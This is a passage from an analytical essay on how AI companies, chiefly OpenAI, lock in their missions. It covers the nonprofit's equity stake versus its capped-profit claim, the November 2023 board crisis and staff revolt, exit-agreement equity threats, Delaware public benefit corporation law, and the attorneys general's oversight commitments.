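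Critics compare the 26% stake with what the nonprofit already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world. The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the nonprofit had been entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows and had voluntarily given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

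The size of the loss depends on two numbers, the final value of the company (*V*) and the total of everybody's caps (*C*):

Old claim = *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*

New claim = 0.26 × *V*

Mowshowitz cited an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps added up to about $272 billion. Mowshowitz thought the estimate was too low even at the time, and OpenAI has raised a lot of money since. The table therefore also shows what the old claim would be worth if the caps totalled $800 billion, a deliberately high guess. The table leaves out the warrant and any later share issues.

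| Final value of OpenAI | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $800 billion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $978 billion | $450 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The old claim is better if OpenAI ends up worth more than about $368 billion using the lower total, or about $1.08 trillion using the higher one. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest if one expects the company to do only fairly well. The warrant makes little difference to this because it pays nothing until the share price has risen tenfold. Starting from the October 2025 valuation, the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion, even if it issued no new shares.

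The table's rows show the company's final value. A company that investors price at $500 billion today could end up worth far more or far less, and that uncertainty made the old claim more valuable. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $100 billion or $900 billion. With caps totaling $800 billion, the old claim would pay nothing in the first case and $100 billion in the second, an average of $50 billion, though the table shows zero for a company worth $500 billion. The 26% stake would still average more, at $130 billion.

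Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thought a plausible case could be made for over $500 billion. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's price at the time. Investors valued the whole company at about $500 billion, and everyone other than the nonprofit ended up with $370 billion of that. At that price, the nonprofit could have lost at most $370 billion, and only if the capped claims had been worthless. It could have lost more only if investors had badly underpriced OpenAI. They may have, since within about a year OpenAI was raising money at two and a half times that price.

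The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI might have grown much more slowly with the caps in place. If it had stalled at $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $228 billion on Levine's figure, which is less than a 26% stake in a company worth more than about $877 billion. But if OpenAI would have reached $1.25 trillion even with the caps, the nonprofit would have had $978 billion instead of $325 billion. The fundraising record doesn't settle how much the caps would have slowed growth, because although investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in 2024, while the caps still existed, by then they could reasonably have expected OpenAI to remove them.

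Ordinary shares also give the Foundation less financial reason to favour risky growth than its old claim did, which matters because it is supposed to put safety first. Suppose it could choose between a cautious plan that makes OpenAI worth $500 billion for certain and a gamble with an even chance of $1 trillion or nothing. Under the old terms, with caps of $272 billion, the cautious plan would bring it $228 billion and the gamble an average of $364 billion, because investors and staff would bear most of the loss if the gamble failed. With a 26% stake, both are worth $130 billion. The new warrant brings back some of the incentive to gamble, but only for very large gains.

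The Foundation has so far spent very little of its new wealth. It started 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares (presumably the warrant), according to a tax filing reported by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets, though it had held the shares for only two months and they were not cash. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion (Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*), which is still less than 1% of its assets.

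Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a court in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). Musk's lawyer asked him why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, and read from a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman had wondered what would take him to $1 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Brockman was not on the board that approved the recapitalisation, but a company whose president stands to gain that much needs somebody else to defend the cap.

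### OpenAI's shares since the restructuring

The October 2025 percentages are already somewhat out of date, because each new share issue dilutes existing holders unless they buy more. Dilution had already reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27% before the restructuring closed (OpenAI's announcement of the new Microsoft terms). At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an undiluted 26% would be worth $325 billion, so the Foundation's shares are probably worth somewhat less.

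OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. It now wants no more than $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

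OpenAI is still private but has filed confidentially for a stock market listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would come at an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). EconoTimes reported on 1 December that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. A listing would make it very hard to bring back the cap, because pension funds and small savers would by then have paid full price for uncapped shares.

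### Caps that have a better chance of lasting

OpenAI has since agreed to a different kind of cap. In May 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026) cited a report that the two companies had limited the total revenue OpenAI must share with Microsoft. This cap should be easier to keep, because OpenAI's shareholders, including its staff, would lose money if anyone lifted it. The 2019 cap, by contrast, was meant to benefit the public, who had no say in the negotiations and had to rely on the nonprofit's board.

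British community interest companies, which also have an asset lock, may by law pay private shareholders no more than 35% of the profits available for distribution. The limit applies from the first profitable year, so shareholders know from the start what they are giving up, and their dividends can still grow with the business. Shareholders can't vote to remove the limit, but the government can loosen the rules. In 2014 it abolished a separate limit on the dividend for each share to make the companies more attractive to investors.

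A limit of 35% would probably be too strict for a company that needs billions of dollars from investors, but an AI company could still avoid a fixed cap on what its investors and staff earn. It could give its nonprofit 26% of the first $1 trillion of value and half of everything above that. If the company reached $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have $2.26 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion from a flat 26% stake. Investors and staff would still gain $960 billion by switching to the flat stake, but under OpenAI's old terms, with caps of $272 billion, they would have gained about $3.4 trillion from the same change.

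## Whether the controlling board can withstand a staff walkout

A board's power to enforce a cap or block a sale is of little use if the company collapses when the board uses it. OpenAI's nonprofit board faced this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and investors took their side.

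### Five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board controlled the whole company. No investor had a seat on it, and the bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague without warning. On 16 November, four of its six members signed a document dismissing Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had a large stake in the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors and held no equity, according to OpenAI (2023).

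The board announced Altman's dismissal at noon in California on Friday 17 November. Its only public reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported that Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

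On Saturday Microsoft prepared the papers for a subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday, after talks about his return had failed, the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had held the post since Friday and wanted Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. That night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board a letter from the staff. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

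By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed the letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed even though he had voted for the dismissal four days earlier. The directors were still prepared to test whether staff would quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Venture capital investors were looking into legal action, and the head of the software company Salesforce publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers.

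On Tuesday Scott made a similar public promise on Microsoft's behalf to every OpenAI employee. Altman and the directors spent the day negotiating over a new board. Microsoft had no seat, but Nadella and Scott objected to some of the candidates by text message. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. A law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

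The legal limits survived, since nobody had amended the charter or taken away any of the board's powers, and the nonprofit could legally have dismissed Altman again the next morning. But the lock clearly failed in practice, because the board had dismissed Altman to keep control of the company, a very damaging step, and then reversed its decision. The directors saw the dismissal as part of their duty to the mission. McCauley testified that they doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and a board can't supervise much without reports it can trust from its chief executive.

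### What staff had at stake

When the board acted, employees were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer due to close in December. The Information reported that a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If current staff had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. The actual average was probably lower, because former employees and other investors could sell too.

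The stakes employees would still have held were much larger. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Altman and Nadella that paying staff for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units (text messages described by Siegler in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*). The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though a recent recruit would have had far less and some early employees far more.

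These employees were trying to avoid a loss, whereas John Lewis's partners in 1999 were hoping for a windfall, but the arithmetic is much the same. Suppose an employee had a stake worth $32 million and thought OpenAI would be worth half as much without Altman. She would lose $16 million if the board got its way and she stayed. If Microsoft matched her whole stake, she would lose nothing by leaving, so she could safely threaten to go.

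Microsoft had verbally agreed to the match, but employees doubted it would honour the promise on equity, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report. That left Altman's return as the only outcome in which they could be fairly sure of their money. By the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the tender offer to collapse or the price to fall, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Thrive put its investment on hold and signalled that it would proceed only if Altman came back, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. He returned, and the sale later closed at the original valuation of $86 billion, Gulf News reported.

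### Why almost everyone signed

Some employees were open about their financial interest. One told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake" (quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*). Business Insider also reported that the letter's drafters were longtime employees, who had the most influence and equity.

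Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman is hard to explain by money alone. He cast it in the middle of a share sale, when his vested units were worth about $4 billion, judging by Lightcap's two totals. He told the court in 2026 why he had changed sides: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (CTech). Saving the company also protected the value of his units.

Loyalty to Altman clearly mattered to some employees. The first promises to resign came on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. Altman and Brockman also seem to have encouraged this loyalty. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". But loyalty is a poor explanation for why several people who distrusted Altman, some of them very senior, signed anyway.

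Murati is the most striking case. She had given Sutskever much of the material for a 52-page memo to the board about Altman's conduct, and she stood by her criticisms in her 2026 deposition. She said she had backed his return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Both accounts fit what Sutskever said, but they deserve some caution because the women gave them more than two years later, when signing had become rather embarrassing for anyone known to have doubted Altman.

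The board made this worse by refusing to explain itself. Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless it showed him evidence of wrongdoing (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Part of the board's complaint was that Altman had misled it about safety, but staff who might have accepted that reason had no way of knowing it.

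Some employees also felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech, relaying Business Insider, and Toner later said that many staff feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. The falling number of people who hadn't signed would have been enough to worry them. It went from hundreds on Monday morning to 23 by the evening, few enough that Altman could easily work out who they were if he returned.

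The most plausible account is that different motives led to the same decision once staff expected the company to collapse. Suppose an employee believes that most of her colleagues will leave if Altman doesn't return. She signs whether she cares most about her shares, her colleagues or safety research, since there will soon be nobody left to do that research. Each signature then makes the collapse look more likely to the next person. The board's silence did much to start this process, and the size of everyone's stake probably sped it up.

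The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether equity led people to sign. Isolating equity's effect would require data on whether people with larger or more nearly saleable holdings signed sooner, and nobody has published those data. Only 23 people did not sign, which left hardly any variation to study. The episode also did not show how many signatories would have left, and a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

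The Guardian's journalists owned no shares and still went on strike against the trust that controlled their employer, so staff don't need equity to revolt. They lost, and the trust sold the Observer during the strike. Unlike OpenAI's staff, they had no offer from a rival to hire all of them at the same pay. Equity may have mattered at OpenAI mostly because Microsoft's promise to replace it made a mass departure look affordable.

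### Staff who acted for the mission

The employees who signed the letter did not think they were breaking their agreement to put OpenAI's mission before their own stakes. They wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company", and complained that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (the full text is in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). The directors were arguably right, since a nonprofit can outlive its business, but this was hard to say to people whose work and savings were in the business.

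Other employees have left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting its purpose. Dario Amodei wrote memos alleging deception by Altman before leaving to found his own company, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). He and several former OpenAI colleagues who shared his objections started Anthropic in 2021 with a new mission lock, but this did nothing to strengthen OpenAI's. When OpenAI's board was in trouble in 2023, it discussed a merger with Anthropic, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony reported by The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but the merger did not happen.

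More safety staff left in 2024, when OpenAI closed both teams that worked on the long-term dangers of AI. Campbell said that about half of her team, including her, left the company instead of taking other jobs there. She also told the court that the directors who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced. She had signed the 2023 letter calling for the old directors to resign because she wanted to protect safety work, but the letter helped to produce a board she trusted less.

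It would be wrong to count Murati among those who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 for the sake of its mission. She left in September, while OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company, and Fortune (2024) pointed out the timing. But she later testified that her concerns about Altman had been "completely management related".

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the restructuring, which at that stage would have ended the nonprofit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen", according to Fortune (2025). By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. The next month OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. It is hard to know how much the brief contributed to that decision, because the attorneys general of two states were also examining the plan.

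These people acted alone or in small groups, and none of them came close to stopping the company. The 2023 revolt, by contrast, was led by popular executives and supported by investors, the largest of which offered everyone a job. A safety researcher who resigns in protest usually gives up her unvested shares, and no trillion-dollar company promises to replace them. Her departure also makes the remaining workforce slightly less likely to back the board the next time it gives up money for the mission.

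That might be changing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

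If those fears are widespread, much of the staff could support a board that refused to release a profitable model, support that OpenAI's directors never had. But Mills relied on just over two dozen sources, and the two companies together employ nearly 10,000 people. The sources described what colleagues believed, and nobody has counted how many employees would resign over a release or accept a lower share price to prevent one.

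### When criticism could cost staff their shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave employees who left in protest a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from disclosing confidential information and from ever disparaging the company. It threatened to cancel the equity of those who refused, including the vested part that employees normally keep when they leave.

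The company also gave them little time. In two cases Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that OpenAI needed a signature within the original seven days. Someone with $3 million of vested units would have had a week to find a lawyer and decide whether being free to criticise the company was worth $3 million.

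Such a term is particularly bad for a mission lock because it most heavily penalizes the people with the most reason to speak. A controlling board or a regulator needs to hear from a researcher who leaves after seeing the company skip a safety review. OpenAI's directors were already short of information. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire.

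After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so. It removed the provision from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to disparage it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman said he had not known about the provision. In his 2025 declaration, Markov accused Altman of lying about that.

The twelve former employees could therefore file their brief without putting vested equity at risk. But staff of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a tender offer. If managers can choose who takes part, they can stop a critic from selling. A well-drafted mission lock would give all holders of vested shares the same right to sell, whatever they have said in public.

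### How to judge a board before a walkout

An outsider can test a board's strength in advance by asking what would happen in the week after it dismissed a popular chief executive, starting with what it would tell the staff. The directors should be able to draft a statement of specific reasons that their lawyers would let them publish within hours. They should also know who would run the company in the meantime, and whether that person has seen the evidence and would defend the decision in front of everybody.

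OpenAI's board had evidence against Altman but had not otherwise prepared to dismiss him. It told Murati about the dismissal only the night before. Toner testified that Murati then wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision and did not see that she herself had a pivotal role in doing so. The two executives who had supplied much of the evidence still worked under Altman, which may be why the directors were so reluctant to discuss it. An independent investigation before the vote would have given the directors findings they could quote without exposing anyone, but OpenAI commissioned one only after Altman returned.

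The board also needs a realistic estimate of how long the company could operate after mass departures. A count of signatures is a poor guide because not everyone who signs may leave. If a third of OpenAI's signatories had left, 521 employees would have remained, but if all of them had left, only 23 would have. The board would do better to list the work that can't stop, such as keeping the product running and the models secure, and name the people who can do it. It might find that 150 particular people could keep the company running for six months, and that the company would fail within a week if they left.

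The board can then offer to pay those people to stay. Paying 100 key employees $5 million each to remain for six months after a change of chief executive would cost $500 million, or 2% of what Microsoft expected to pay for the whole staff. The board would need to have the money in reserve and be able to spend it without the approval of the executive it was dismissing. Even then, a company that must raise new capital every few months will struggle to wait out a revolt, because its investors can refuse to provide more money.

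The hardest part of withstanding a walkout is preventing a rival from hiring all the staff at matching pay. OpenAI is based in California, where courts generally won't enforce a contract that bars staff from joining a competitor. The board can make mass hiring more expensive, and a rising share price also adds to the expense. In 2026 OpenAI bought shares from employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech, roughly ten times the 2023 valuation. If staff still owned the same fraction of the company as in 2023, matching their equity would now cost about $250 billion. Very few companies could offer that, but a rival might need only the best few hundred people, and it could pay them in its own shares over several years.

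A walkout is a greater threat to a board if the staff can continue their work at their new employer. Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing, so employees who moved there could have carried on with much of the same work. A rival without a licence would have gained the staff but not the models. To judge a board's position, it therefore helps to check in the contracts with its largest investors whether a single company has a licence to the technology, controls the computing and is free to recruit the staff.

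A founder could negotiate a clause that suspends an investor's licence if the investor hires more than, say, 5% of the company's workforce within a year. The clause would need legal advice, because competition law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff. It would also have to be in place before a crisis. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to go to Microsoft's competitors, and an investor that thinks that way will make staff an offer even if it would prefer them to stay.

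## Who can amend the charter and who can enforce it

Staff and investors who fail to force out a board may still be able to amend the charter that gives the board its powers. They need enough votes and, at some companies, permission from whoever holds a special share. If the charter is unchanged but managers stop following it, the mission lock depends on someone being willing and able to sue.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

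The directors of a Delaware PBC have to balance profit against other people's interests, but only shareholders can sue them over that balance. Under the Delaware Code, a person's interest in the public benefit does not create a duty for the directors to that person. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares, whichever is less.

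Under the rule for listed companies, some employees could own enough shares to sue. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, an employee would need about 24,100 shares, not counting options or restricted stock units that have yet to turn into shares. OpenAI is private, so the 2% rule applies. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gave OpenAI's valuation in May as $852 billion, so the minimum holding would have been about $17 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could have met it alone with his stake of about $30 billion. A dozen employees acting together would have needed an average of about $1.4 billion each.

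Shareholders who can afford to sue will probably lose if the directors informed themselves properly before deciding. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties, in July 2026, concerned a financing deal at MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for their education. MPower turned to the deal after an attempt to raise equity, begun in late 2024, had failed (Cooley, 2026). The shareholders who sued conceded that the committee behind the deal was disinterested, and they did not challenge how it had weighed anyone else's interests. They lost under a provision that works like the business judgment rule, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Under that rule, courts leave informed and disinterested decisions alone unless they waste the company's assets.

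This protection applies equally to a board that turns down a high bid to keep its mission and to one that studies the same bid carefully and accepts it. Simmerman and colleagues noted that the court alluded to closer scrutiny when a PBC sells control, though the court suggested that MPower's committee would have passed that test too.

A founder can use the charter to strengthen the duty. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors with no conflict of interest who get the balance wrong aren't treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally for that reason alone, so the company can still shield them from damages. Removing this protection would put directors' own money at risk and might make them harder to recruit. Requiring better reports has fewer drawbacks. The statute requires a report on the public benefit only every two years and only to shareholders, and the board chooses the standards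 for judging itself. A charter can require annual public reports and an outside standard.

### From two-thirds to a simple majority

When Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013, an ordinary company needed approval from 90% of each class of its shares to become one. A PBC needed two-thirds of each class to give up the status, so at first it was easier to leave than to join. In 2015 the legislature cut the vote for joining to two-thirds of the voting stock. On 16 July 2020 it abolished both supermajority requirements, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reported. Since then, a majority of the outstanding voting shares has been enough to adopt or give up the status, unless a company's charter requires more. Almost all other states with similar laws required two-thirds, according to Goodwin's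 *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020).

Suppose a foundation owns 35% of a PBC's votes, investors own 45% and staff own 20%. The foundation opposes dropping the status and every investor supports it. The staff support needed is:

Fraction of staff votes needed = (threshold − investors' yes votes) ÷ staff votes

If a simple majority can amend the charter, investors with 45% of the votes need the support of (50 − 45) ÷ 20, or just over a quarter, of the staff's votes. If staff shares are as unequal as in the earlier example of 4,000 employees, the 40 founders and top executives hold 40% of them and could supply those votes alone. With a two-thirds threshold, the change fails even if every employee supports it, because investors and staff together have only 65%. The 2020 reform would therefore have removed this foundation's veto, unless the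 foundation had written the old threshold into the charter.

The law requires a majority of all outstanding shares to approve the change, so shareholders who don't vote count against it. If investors with a fifth of the investors' shares don't vote, the other investors supply 36% of all possible votes instead of 45%, and the change needs just over 70% of the staff's votes to pass. The executives and the 360 early employees together have 75% of the staff's votes, so they could pass it even if the other 3,600 staff opposed it.

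The board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. If investors and staff with 65% of the votes elected the directors, they could replace a board that opposed the amendment with one that would propose it. They couldn't do this if the foundation appointed the directors. The power to choose the board can therefore protect a PBC charter better than a large block of ordinary votes.

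### xAI, Etsy and Veeva

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). By May 2024 it had dropped the status without announcing it, and the press didn't notice for more than a year. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) records that when Musk and xAI later asked the court to restrain OpenAI, they still told the judge that Musk had started xAI as a PBC. At a private company with one dominant owner, the status lasts only as long as that owner wants. A charter could at least require the company to announce a change in advance.

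Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, never had benefit status in law, though it is sometimes described as having given it up. It had a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies on their social and environmental conduct. To keep the certificate, Etsy had to become a PBC, which in 2017 still required the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock. That May, after a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares had called for deep cuts, Etsy replaced its chief executive and began laying off staff. Late in the year it let the certificate lapse, which needed no shareholder vote, and did not put a conversion to its shareholders. The new chief executive might have made the same choice without the hedge fund.

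Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC after its shareholders voted for the change in January 2021. Six months earlier, Delaware had lowered the threshold for such votes to a simple majority. Veeva's conversion is the best argument for the 2020 reform, since investors are easier to persuade to try a form that is easy to leave. But its mission lock is untested. Shareholders gave up no money on the day they voted, and they could reverse the decision by the same simple majority if the board proposed it.

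### How Pennsylvania stopped the sale of Hershey

In 2002 the trust that controlled Hershey, the American chocolate maker, decided to explore a sale. The trust supports a school for poor children and owned about 31% of Hershey's shares, with 77% of the votes. Over half its wealth was in Hershey, so the trustees had an ordinary investor's reason to diversify. The proceeds would have gone to the school, not to the trustees. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion for the whole business.

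Workers and residents of Hershey, the company's home town, campaigned against the sale because they feared for the factory. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a local court to stop it. He could do so without being a shareholder or a donor to the trust, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The judge issued an injunction in early September, and about two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Pennsylvania then changed its law to require trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before they sell.

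The lock held against a firm and very large offer, as few others in this field have. But it's debatable whether Fisher was protecting the trust's purpose. He argued mainly that the sale would harm the town, and he was running for governor that autumn. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later studied Hershey's share price and estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. On that estimate, the school's pupils bore a large part of the cost of saving other people's jobs. A founder who relies on an attorney general to enforce a charter is relying on someone who answers to local voters, and they may care about something that isn't in the charter.

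### California's health plans

California's regulators allowed several nonprofit health insurers to become businesses in the 1980s and 1990s, but they came to insist that the value the insurers had built up as nonprofits stay with charity. When Health Net converted in 1992, it had to endow the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. Regulators and legislators objected that the charity's wealth was passing to private owners. Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996 by endowing two foundations with more than $3 billion.

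The companies needed the regulators' approval, and the regulators used that leverage to preserve the money for charity. The insurers stopped being charities and could pursue profit like any competitor. This arrangement suits a mission that almost any rich foundation could carry out, such as improving Californians' health. It is less suitable for a company like OpenAI, because a foundation that gave away billions in grants could do little to make a former subsidiary's models safer.

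### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as "serious misconceptions". The petitioners had no vote in OpenAI, but Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, could threaten to go to court. Jennings had opened her own review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, for it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that a Delaware attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

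OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to. The company and the two offices then negotiated for months over a new structure, in which the nonprofit would exchange its claim to profits above the cap on investors' returns for an ordinary equity stake. In October 2025, both attorneys general announced that they would not object, in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

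The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. Both states' documents use "sole" only for appointment, so they don't rule out removal by other shareholders, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacement. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Staff and investors, who received about 74% of the equity, therefore can't vote to drop the mission on their own, whereas staff and investors at an ordinary PBC could.

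On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is much stricter than the PBC statute's balancing duty. A safety committee made up of the nonprofit's directors can halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors, including anything they receive on safety.

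The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes further on supervision than Delaware's announcement. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general's office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in the rights of its Class N shares. The office can hire experts to review any of these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it.

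Twenty-one days is very little time, given that Jennings spent more than a year on the restructuring, including several months on the final plan alone. Under the agreement, though, the period doesn't begin until OpenAI's notice includes every material fact. The attorney general still has no veto. If the nonprofit's directors decided to surrender the Class N shares, which the memorandum leaves in their control, California would have to find legal grounds to stop them.

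Those directors are the weakest part of the arrangement. Both states required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two people, including Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board. All the others can sit on both boards and would then be supervising themselves. California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a modest remedy. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but the failure of that attempt supports his wider point.

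The memorandum also requires notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of California, and its preamble emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings the state. Bonta had good reason to want both, but a future attorney general might find it awkward to sue a major employer over its mission.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors usually can't sue a charity for changing course, because enforcing its purpose is the attorney general's job. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, sued anyway in August 2024. By November the complaint contained 26 claims, from breach of charitable trust to violations of competition law. He also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the suit. When Bonta didn't respond, Musk named him as a defendant, and Bonta asked the court to dismiss the case against him.

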